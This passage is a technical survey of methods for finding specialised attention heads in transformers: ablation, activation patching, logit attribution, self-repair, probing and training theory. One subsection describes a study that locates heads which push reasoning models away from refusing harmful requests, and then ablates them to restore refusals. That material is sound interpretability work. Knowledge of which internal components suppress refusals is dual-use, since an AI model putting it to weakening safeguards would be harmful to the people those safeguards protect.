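Ablating the AG heads harms QNLI performance four times as much as ablating random heads. In this model, about 27 of the 43 top heads for AG (62%) were also top heads for QNLI, whereas two random selections would share about 13. Both lists seem to contain a core of generally useful heads, and the dissociation score reflects the effect of the other heads.

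There is better evidence that training on the tasks produced some real separation. Both scores were positive for all ten pairs of the five tasks. When the researchers froze BERT-base and trained only the output layers, the mean score was 6.3 points lower. The score was also lower for more similar tasks, as expected if similar tasks share more heads.

### Removing one head from a small network

Small networks give clearer results, because the experimenter can remove single heads and knows exactly what each task requires. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained a network with four layers of eight heads to predict the output of several pseudorandom number generators. These look random but follow a fixed rule. Each generator computes a hidden number from the previous one,

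s_i = (a · s_{i−1} + c) mod m

and then disguises it. The truncated generator outputs only the leading bits of the hidden number. Another, XSLRR, combines the number's two halves and rotates the bits. The network receives sequences from all the generators without labels, and has to work out which rule applies.

Tao and Barkeshli zeroed the values of one head at a time and measured accuracy on the 512th number, where the intact network was over 90% accurate. In the last layer, removing head 0 or 6 greatly reduced accuracy on the truncated generator and hardly affected XSLRR. Removing head 3 or 5 had the opposite effect. This is a double dissociation between single heads, and much clearer than anything in BERT. Such differences were clear in the last three layers, which makes sense if all the generators share the early steps of the calculation.

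In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation within a single task. They trained a one-layer, three-head network to multiply a long number by a single digit and write the answer from right to left. They replaced each head's output with its mean and measured the loss on examples of three subtasks.

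| Head removed | Multiplying two digits | Carrying | A carry that causes another carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

The heads are specialised, but no subtask depends on one head alone. Each subtask has one key head, and removing it raises the loss above 2.3, the loss from guessing digits at random, so the network is confidently wrong. Removing a different head can still raise the loss to 1.258, which means that the correct digit typically gets a probability of only 28%, down from almost 100%, although Qiu and colleagues describe these other effects as minor.

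Qiu and colleagues chose three heads because that gave the clearest separation. With fewer heads, one head handled several subtasks, and with more, several heads did the same subtask. Even a single head reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for three. Networks trained from other seeds behaved similarly, so the division of labour doesn't seem to be specific to one run, but it does depend on the number of heads.

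### Activation patching

Ablation shows that a head matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching comes closer to showing this by replacing the head's activation with its value on a carefully chosen second input. In effect, it is resample ablation with a matched input instead of a random one.

The copying task shows how it works. The clean input is the one from the first section, where each label is the first symbol of its string and the answer to jaegm: is j. The corrupted input has the same strings and the same question, but its labels are the last symbols, so the answer is m. The experimenter

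1. runs the network on the clean input and stores every head's output,
2. runs it on the corrupted input and records the score of j minus the score of m,
3. repeats the corrupted run with one head's output replaced by the stored one, and
4. checks how far the answer has moved back towards j.

The usual measure is the recovery,

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

where M is the difference between the two scores. If M is 6 on the clean input, −6 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, the recovery is (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75. A recovery of 1 means that this one head's output restores the clean result in full, and 0 means that it makes no difference.

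Only the labels differ between the two inputs, so a successful patch shows that the head carries information about which rule applies. A head that does the same thing under both rules, such as locating the question string, has the same output in both runs, so its recovery is zero. Patching therefore finds only what differs between two tasks, and it would miss this head even if ablating it would ruin both.

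Patching every part separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effect with gradients, much as Michel's group did for ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two such methods to select the most important heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five language models. For the same task, the two methods' selections shared only 23% of their combined parts. The more widely used method's selections for two different tasks shared 56%. A list of important parts may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

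### Direct logit attribution

The network's output scores, or logits, are a sum with one term for each part, so it is possible to read off a head's contribution without changing anything. This is direct logit attribution. It takes the vector that the head adds to the stream and multiplies it by the column of the final matrix that belongs to a given token:

contribution of head h to token t = (output of h) · u_t

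In the toy example from the first section, one head added (0.67, 0.24) and the other (0.10, 0.60), where the first number counts towards j and the second towards m. The first head adds 0.43 more to j than to m, and the second adds 0.50 more to m than to j. In a real network, the experimenter also has to fix the scale of the final layer normalisation at its value in that run.

The method measures only the direct path from the head to the output. In the two-step arrangement described earlier, the layer-one head that checks the labels may contribute nothing directly and still be essential. Ahmad and colleagues note that the method becomes less reliable the further a part is from the output. They think this is why earlier studies that relied on the method found compensating parts only in late layers.

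### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a task if the network fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other candidates. Ablation tests necessity. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run is closer to a test of sufficiency, though the rest of the network still has to work. The two can give opposite answers, as a network with two heads shows:

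| Arrangement | Remove one head | Patch one clean head into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No harm | Full recovery |
| The task needs both heads | Complete failure | No recovery |

An experimenter who used only one of these tests would miss both heads in one of the two arrangements.

Another test of sufficiency is to remove everything except the chosen heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) did this with a Llama model of about three billion parameters. One group of heads, labelled "near-zero", kept 69.9% of the model's accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed. Removing this group from the intact model lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. Evidently, either other heads could do the same work or some of the removed heads had been reducing accuracy.

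A part of the network can be necessary for a task without being specialised for it. Li and Subramani found that for most of their tasks, removing the parts selected for the task did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the parts selected for a different task did almost as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one selection method and 5.4 for the other. The selections shared many feed-forward blocks, which were necessary for nearly every task.

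When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead, removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than removing another task's. But the selected neurons varied greatly between examples. In a typical example, only about 4% of the selected neurons were also selected in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. Smaller units look more specialised, but it is harder to find a fixed set of them that serves the whole task.

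### Self-repair

Ablation also underestimates a part's contribution if later parts make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups.

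Direct logit attribution makes it possible to measure the compensation. If nothing compensates, removing a head should change the correct token's score by exactly the change in the head's direct contribution. Any difference is self-repair:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head's contribution falls by 1.0 but the score falls by only 0.4, the self-repair is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was rarely complete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later layer could compensate. Layer normalisation can explain part of the self-repair, because removing a head changes the scale of everything that remains.

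The best-studied example is the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model prefers Mary to John by a margin of 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. This small change understates the heads' importance, because the model also has eight known backup heads for this task. Removing the backup heads together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

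The backups are just as hard to find, because removing one from the intact model has little effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement that examines one head at a time in the intact network. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This requires only two ablations per head, instead of a search through all combinations.

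The ranking placed a known backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. The figure dropped to 40%, no better than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

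Backup components can bias tests of specialisation. Suppose two tasks rely on head X, but only one has a backup for it. Removing X will harm only the task without a backup, so X will look specialised for that task. The same bias can affect a comparison between two networks if one has more backups than the other.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less and the score recovers. The two heads account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. The term "self-repair" may be misleading because it suggests that the network reacts to damage, while these heads follow the same rule as before.

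Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is how self-repair works in general. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false signal, and changed the strength of that signal step by step. The contributions of later parts changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then jump. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the changes in strength, and 52 of those pushed against the signal even in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed.

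These experiments cover only one kind of question with a one-word answer, so they don't establish a general rule. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the straight-line pattern, and all seven opposed the name movers. *Copy Suppression* also describes heads in the same circuit that have no large negative effect in the intact model and start to contribute only after the name movers are removed. The circuit probably contains both kinds, and an ordinary ablation cannot distinguish them because it tests only one dose.

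## What can probes show about specialisation, and what can they not show?

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can extract a given piece of information from a network's internal values. Probing leaves the network unchanged, whereas ablation and patching alter it and measure the effect on its answers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many points at once.

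### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether the copying network has worked out by the end of layer one which rule applies. We would

1. run the network on a few thousand inputs and store the residual-stream vector at the final colon after layer one,
2. label each vector 1 if its input follows the first-symbol rule and 0 if it follows the last-symbol rule,
3. fit a logistic regression to most of these vectors, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and
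4. measure how often the regression is right on the vectors we held out.

The regression computes

P(first-symbol rule | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the stored vector, and fitting chooses the vector w and the number b. Take vectors of two numbers instead of 128, and suppose that fitting gives w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (2, 1) the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. For h = (0, 1) the sum is −1.5, and the probability is 0.18. With more than two labels, the softmax function replaces σ.

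The accuracy needs a baseline. If 86% of the examples have the same label, a probe that always gives that label scores 86%.

### Finding the layer where information becomes readable

Alain and Bengio fitted separate probes to many layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict what an image shows. The probes' error was 99% on the raw pixels, 76% after seven blocks, 51% after thirteen and 31% after sixteen.

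Each layer of the network receives only the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the image. The pixels of a photograph already determine whether it contains a lion, and later layers put that answer into a form that a linear classifier can read. A probe therefore measures how readable information is, and a rise in its accuracy between two layers means that something between them made the information more readable.

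The layer-by-layer profile depends on the task as well as the architecture. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained four-layer transformers on different tasks. In networks that track bracket nesting depth, probes could read the depth almost perfectly after the first layer. When the task was to track whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones so far, probe accuracy rose gradually and peaked in the last layer.

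Information that a transformer's first layer writes to the residual stream usually stays there, so a probe may read it from every later layer even if those layers don't use it. To find out which head supplies the information, one has to probe each head's own output, and several heads may still supply the same information. In Jiang's bracket networks, the four heads of the first layer attended to unmatched open brackets almost equally, with average attention shares of 0.221 or 0.222. Nesting depth was easy to read in that layer, but no head appeared to specialise in it.

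### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn to solve a task that the network has not solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

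| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on random tags. A narrow hidden layer helped, much as Béna and Goodman's five-unit bottleneck did. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from it.

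Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task, so a probe does best there by simply memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy than on the trained model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, which makes it hard to compare selectivity between networks.

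A better control targets a specific shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted success from a language model's hidden states. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. The real probes outscored the control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

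### Information that the network does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined questions that a model got wrong by picking the wrong candidate from its input. A linear probe on the last layer still identified the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, where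 the model's task was to name a word visible in its input.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | BERT intact | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
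| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can easily use BERT's last layer to identify where phrases start, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information. Part-of-speech information clearly matters for prediction. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random hurt prediction almost as much.

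Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the harm from deleting that property, but they tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation. The results also depend on the task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, deleting the information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries for this task.

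The layer where probes read a property most accurately may not be the layer where that property matters most to the model's performance. Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT harmed its guesses of hidden words most around layers 3 and 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. Jiang deleted one probe direction at a time from Pythia-160M, a twelve-layer language model fine-tuned to track bracket depth. Probes read the depth best in the last layer, but the deletion did the most harm in the eighth, where it reduced accuracy by 30 points.

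### Deleting one direction is not enough

Many experimenters delete only the probe's direction, w, and if the network's accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that the network doesn't use the information. Jiang shows why this inference fails. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy, and so can the rest of the network.

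New probes that Jiang fitted after such deletions recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In the odd-or-even networks, deleting one direction reduced the accuracy above guessing by less than 5%. Deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, reduced it by 94.5% on average in the transformers, compared with 0.1% for deleting the same number of random directions. An experimenter who had stopped after one direction would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Repeated deletion removed about 96 of 128 dimensions, but new probes sometimes still did better than guessing, so even this test was incomplete.

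A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in a version of Gemma-2-9B and split its direction into many narrower features. Removing the features that affected both the probe and the model's answer reversed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that affected only the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%.

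The effect of a deletion also depends on where it is made. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to continue strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could partly read the nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but deleting a few of the probes' directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Preventing the second layer's head from attending to the matching bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a random position cut accuracy by 1.4.

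The head uses the probes' directions for depth and distance to decide where to attend. When Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the head's queries and keys, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 or more, from nearly 1. Deleting a direction after the last attention block cannot change what that block has already read, which may explain why the results conflict.

### Information that the probe cannot read

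A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, each either 1 or −1. They have the same sign under the first-symbol rule, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs under the last-symbol rule, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The output determines the rule, but if all four pairs are equally common, the best-fitting logistic regression gives each rule a probability of 0.5 for every pair. A feed-forward block could easily separate the two rules, and so could a probe with a hidden layer, but such a probe is also better at memorising.

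In BERT, for example, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers until linear probes on that layer failed. For visible words, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. Those layers worked almost entirely from the altered vectors, so most of the information must have survived in a form that the linear probes could not read.

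Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both errors in one network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count shapes. They then patched activations between two images, one with a square and a rectangle and one with only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's vector from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the square was the same in both. Probes could recover little information about the count from these vectors. In the last layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching the vectors no longer changed the answer.

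The vectors in the middle layers may carry only a rough or partial count. This could explain the probes' weak results there, because the probes had to predict the exact count, from 1 to 10. The information isn't necessarily in a nonlinear form. In a test with four shapes, patching up to three of them never restored the full answer.

### Choosing heads by the words they write

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for heads that specialise in particular kinds of words. They did not train a probe. They used the model's own final matrix, which contains one vector for each token, and compared these vectors with what each head adds to the residual stream. To find heads for country names, for example, they

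1. kept only the token vectors that belong to country names,
2. collected a head's outputs on many questions,
3. picked the country vector that best matched these outputs taken together,
4. approximated the outputs using all the vectors picked so far, and
5. repeated the last two steps on whatever remained unexplained, typically 50 times in all.

A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen vectors explain. Basile and colleagues then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs, so a head that normally adds r to the stream adds −r instead. This is twice as large a change as zero ablation, and it pushes the model away from the chosen words.

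In Mistral-7B, a language model, reversing eight heads (0.8% of the total) clearly impaired answers that were country names. Other answers got worse more slowly as more heads were reversed. A simpler method, which picked the heads whose outputs gave country names the highest average scores, found heads that mattered equally for both kinds of answer. The comparison between the two methods is better evidence of specialisation than the control with random heads, which had little effect on any answers.

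Basile and colleagues also tested toxic text from Mistral-7B and image tasks in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text. Each number below is relative to the intact model, which scores 1.

| Measure | Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Simpler method | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions of web text | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Accuracy on handwritten digits | 32 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
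| Accuracy on textures | 16 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment words in captions | 8 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.10 |

The effect on captions is the most specific. Reversing the outputs of eight heads removed 90% of the sentiment words, while the captions kept 99% of their original similarity to human ones. Multiplying the same outputs by 5 instead produced about four times as many sentiment words. The digit heads have a broader function, since reversing them also impaired the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

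The method depends on the word list and finds heads whose outputs already point towards words on it. Like direct logit attribution, it can miss early heads that affect the output through later heads.

### Scoring each head with a refusal probe

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a trained probe to score heads in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's vector at the last token before the answer. It predicted whether the model would refuse, with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer.

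To find the heads responsible for the drop, Yin and colleagues isolated Δh, the vector that each head alone adds to the stream at that point. The head's score is

s = w · Δh + b

with w and b from the probe. This is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of a token's column. A few heads had strongly negative scores, which suggests that they push the model away from refusing.

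The score therefore also ignores any effect through later layers. The probe's training data confound refusal with harmfulness, because every refused request was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The probe could therefore reach high accuracy by detecting harmful content, and a head with a negative score might only make a request look less harmful.

Yin and colleagues therefore checked the scores by ablation. Removing 3% of the heads, chosen by score, reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Before any intervention, two of the models had rates of 31% and 32% on one of the test sets. The scores evidently identify heads that affect behaviour, which the probe alone could not have shown.

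The ablation doesn't show that these heads are specialised for refusal. Both test sets contained only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. A lower rate of harmful answers could also result from damage to the model's ability to write coherent text. Yin and colleagues limited the ablation to 3% of heads in these tests because removing many more can make the output collapse.

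### Combining a probe with an ablation

Suppose a probe reads the current rule from one head of the copying network with 98% accuracy. The rest of the network may not use this information. Suppose also that removing the head lowers accuracy on both rules to 50%. The ablation alone would not show what the head contributes. Together, the two results suggest that the head supplies the rule, but a head can carry several kinds of information at once, and the network may depend on one of the other kinds.

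A stricter experiment would erase from the head's output only the information about which rule applies. A newly fitted probe should then do no better than chance, and deleting the same number of random directions should barely reduce the network's accuracy. If the network still copies the first or last symbol but no longer picks the right one, it relies on this head for that information. The head would still not be specialised for either rule, because both tasks depend on knowing which rule applies.

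The same combination can show that a network does not need information that a probe can read. Jiang found a clear case in an odd-or-even network that was not a transformer. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing, but the network still solved the task. The answer could have survived in the probed activations in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot detect. Even so, this result is much stronger evidence than the first probe's success or a harmless deletion of one direction would have been.

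## Why do some heads specialise during training while others stay redundant?

The heads in a layer all have the same design, so swapping two of them, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two heads started with identical weights, they would affect the loss in the same way, so every training step would change them equally and they would stay identical. Heads can become different only because their random starting weights differ, and the random choice of training examples can add to the difference.

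These random differences initially have nothing to do with the task. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) use a model simple enough to solve with equations to show how training turns them into differences in function. The model also suggests why some heads remain redundant.

### Finding one token among noise

Each input consists of L tokens, and each token is a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the network has to output that token. The signal combines F hidden directions, k*₁ to k*_F, which are the same for every input:

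signal = θ₁k*₁ + … + θ_F k*_F

The numbers θ vary between inputs. The simplest version has two directions. The first always has the same strength, while the second has a fixed strength but a random sign, so it points one way in half of the inputs and the opposite way in the rest.

The network is a single attention block with H heads. Each head has one trainable vector, k_h, which it compares with every token x_ℓ to compute attention weights:

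a_hℓ = exp(k_h · x_ℓ) / Σ_j exp(k_h · x_j)

output = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_ℓ a_hℓ x_ℓ

This is the attention formula from the first section with a fixed query and with the tokens themselves as values. The network then averages the heads' outputs. For large D, the loss simplifies to

loss = E Σ_ℓ (t_ℓ − ā_ℓ)²

where E is the average over inputs, t_ℓ is 1 for the token with the signal and 0 for the others, and ā_ℓ is the attention that token ℓ receives, averaged over the heads.

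An idealised example shows what the network gains if its heads differ. Suppose there are five tokens, two heads, and only the direction with the random sign. A head that points the same way as the signal puts all its attention on the correct token, while a head that points the opposite way spreads its attention evenly over the other four.

| The two heads | Attention on the right token | Average loss |
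|---|---|---|
| Ignore the direction | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Point the same way | 1 on half of the inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.63 |
| Point opposite ways | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Opposite heads have half the loss of identical ones. The remaining question is how training gets there from a random start.

### A fast common phase and a slow split

Sagitova and colleagues follow training through the alignment of each head with each hidden direction,

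m_hf = k_h · k*_f

together with a few numbers for the parts of the heads' vectors that lie outside the hidden directions. These few numbers replace the H × D weights, and their predicted paths agree closely with simulations at D = 10,000.

All alignments start near zero. Turning a head towards the constant direction helps on every input, so all the heads turn that way together. The training time this takes does not depend on D, but the number of examples needed is proportional to D. At the end of this phase, the heads all still do the same job.

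Turning a head slightly towards the direction with the random sign helps on half of the inputs and does equal harm on the other half, so at first training has no slope to follow. But the loss curves downwards on both sides, and a head that leans slightly one way by chance will lean further. The lean grows exponentially:

m(τ) = m(0) e^(cτ)

Here τ is training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), and c measures how strongly the loss curves downwards. The starting lean is about η/√D, where η is the size of the starting weights, so the heads split after a time of roughly

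τ ≈ (1/c) log(√D / η)

With D = 10,000 and η = 1, the starting lean is about 0.01 and has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 4.6/c. With D = 1,000,000, it has to grow a thousandfold, which takes 6.9/c. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to D log D, slightly faster than in the first phase. In a simulation with two heads and D = 10,000, the heads began to align with the constant direction by time 1, but the differences between them stayed close to zero until they split at about time 10.

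A quantity that grows exponentially from a tiny value stays negligible for a long time, then appears to change suddenly. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the change becomes perfectly sharp as D goes to infinity. They support this with simulations and an informal argument, but have not proved it.

The loss falls fastest when half the heads lean each way. If chance initially puts too many heads on one side, some later switch, so the network can still end up with an even division of labour.

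When there are several hidden directions of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first, because its c is largest, and then the others in decreasing order of strength. They learn directions of equal strength at the same time. Sagitova and colleagues connect this with language models, which learn which words tend to follow each other before they learn longer patterns.

Each head specialises in one type of input, defined by a combination of signs, rather than in one direction. With two directions of random sign and four heads, one head learns the combination (+, +), and the others learn (+, −), (−, +) and (−, −). An experimenter looking for a head that handles only the first direction would find none, even though the heads had divided the work.

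### Why surplus heads remain

Two directions have only four combinations of signs, so with eight heads, some must share a combination. More generally, a network with more heads than there are distinct signals in its task will contain heads that add little. Sagitova and colleagues trained networks with eight heads (H) on data with four hidden directions (F), then removed heads one at a time and rescaled the output of the rest. They could remove about H − F heads, here four, without much loss of performance.

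These surplus heads can still add noise to the output. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when it finds no signal. In the five-token example, the head that points the wrong way keeps the loss at 0.31 instead of zero. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if the signal can point in opposite directions, no choice of weights brings the loss of the ordinary softmax network to zero. Scaling each head's output by a fixed amount does not solve the problem, because the head that should contribute nothing changes from one input to the next.

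They therefore compared softmax with two alternatives. Softmax-1, from earlier work, adds a constant to the denominator, so that a head with only low scores has a total attention well below one and almost switches off. Their own Bayes-softmax divides by the total over all the heads:

a_hℓ = exp(k_h · x_ℓ + b_h) / [(1/H) Σ_g Σ_j exp(k_g · x_j + b_g)]

The sums over g and j cover all heads and all tokens, and b_h is a trainable number for each head. A head with high scores now takes attention away from the others. If this network has one head for every possible signal, it can match the lowest error any method could achieve.

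Heads also specialise more cleanly with Bayes-softmax than with ordinary softmax, tending to learn single directions instead of combinations. In one test, a network with ten heads had to find a handwritten digit among patches of pure noise. Every head learned a blend of digits under ordinary softmax, while different heads learned clearly different digits under Bayes-softmax.

Surplus heads stayed redundant even when the model could switch them off, and the estimate of H − F removable heads held for all three formulas. Removing more heads than that reduced performance more steeply with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax, which suggests that the remaining heads were more specialised. Redundancy in this model therefore comes mainly from having more heads than distinct signals, while the softmax formula determines how much noise the surplus heads add.

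The model has no feed-forward blocks or output matrices, which could filter out some of that noise in a real transformer. In a different solvable model, where the network learns linear regression from examples in its input, redundant heads are harmless in the long run. Heads emerge in stages in both models, so their staged emergence looks more robust than the harm from surplus heads. The first model also has only one layer, so it has no later heads to compensate for the loss of earlier ones and does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

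### A threshold in the amount of data

In these calculations every training step uses new examples, so the network cannot train for longer without also seeing more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separate training time from the amount of data by fixing a set of N examples and asking which weights minimise the training loss, however long it takes to find them. The loss includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights, and the key quantity is the number of examples per dimension, α = N/D.

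The threshold is easiest to derive when the penalty is strong and all the hidden directions have random signs. For a small alignment m with the strongest direction, the quantity that training minimises is then approximately

constant + ½(λ − αC) m²

where C measures how strongly the loss curves downwards, like c above. When α is below λ/C, the bracket is positive, and any alignment adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. The best network then has m = 0, and its heads do not specialise. When α is above λ/C, the bracket is negative and the best network has specialised heads. If λ is 3 and C is 0.5 (an invented value), the threshold is α = 6, or 30,000 examples when D is 5,000.

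The same C determines how fast the heads split when every example is new. In the limit of a strong penalty, large D and small starting weights,

α_c / λ = τ / log(√D / η) = 1/C

where α_c is the threshold and τ is the time of the first split. A direction that heads pick up late in training is therefore also one that takes a lot of data to justify. If this carries over to real networks, some specialised heads appear late because the network needs more evidence, and a better training algorithm would not make them appear on much less data.

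At the threshold, the alignment grows smoothly from zero, and the test error stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly. Weaker directions have higher thresholds. With four heads and two directions of strengths 5 and 4, the heads learn the stronger direction at a lower α than the weaker one. Below the first threshold, adding data initially increases the test error because the network fits accidental patterns in the examples.

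A weak penalty can create an intermediate range of α in which the heads differ but have learned nothing useful. The difference between their vectors fits chance patterns in the training set and is unrelated to the hidden directions. The heads then need more data before they specialise. This is another reason not to infer specialisation from attention patterns alone.

The theory uses the replica method from statistical physics, which relies on an assumption that nobody has proved for this kind of network. In the cases Catteau and colleagues simulated, with ten seeds each, the trained networks matched the theory's predictions.

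### Grammar heads in a small BERT

Catteau and colleagues also looked for a threshold in a language model, a small version of BERT with four layers of eight heads. They trained it to guess hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia, using training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with five seeds for each size. They fixed the hidden words in advance, because hiding different words on each pass would have acted as extra data. From each run they kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out text.

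They then tested whether any head's attention followed the grammatical links between words. In a standard grammatical analysis, every word except the main one depends on a parent. In "the dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "barked". For each head, they took each word's strongest attention link, either from the word or to it, and checked whether it led to the word's parent. The score is the share of parents that the single best head finds in 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences.

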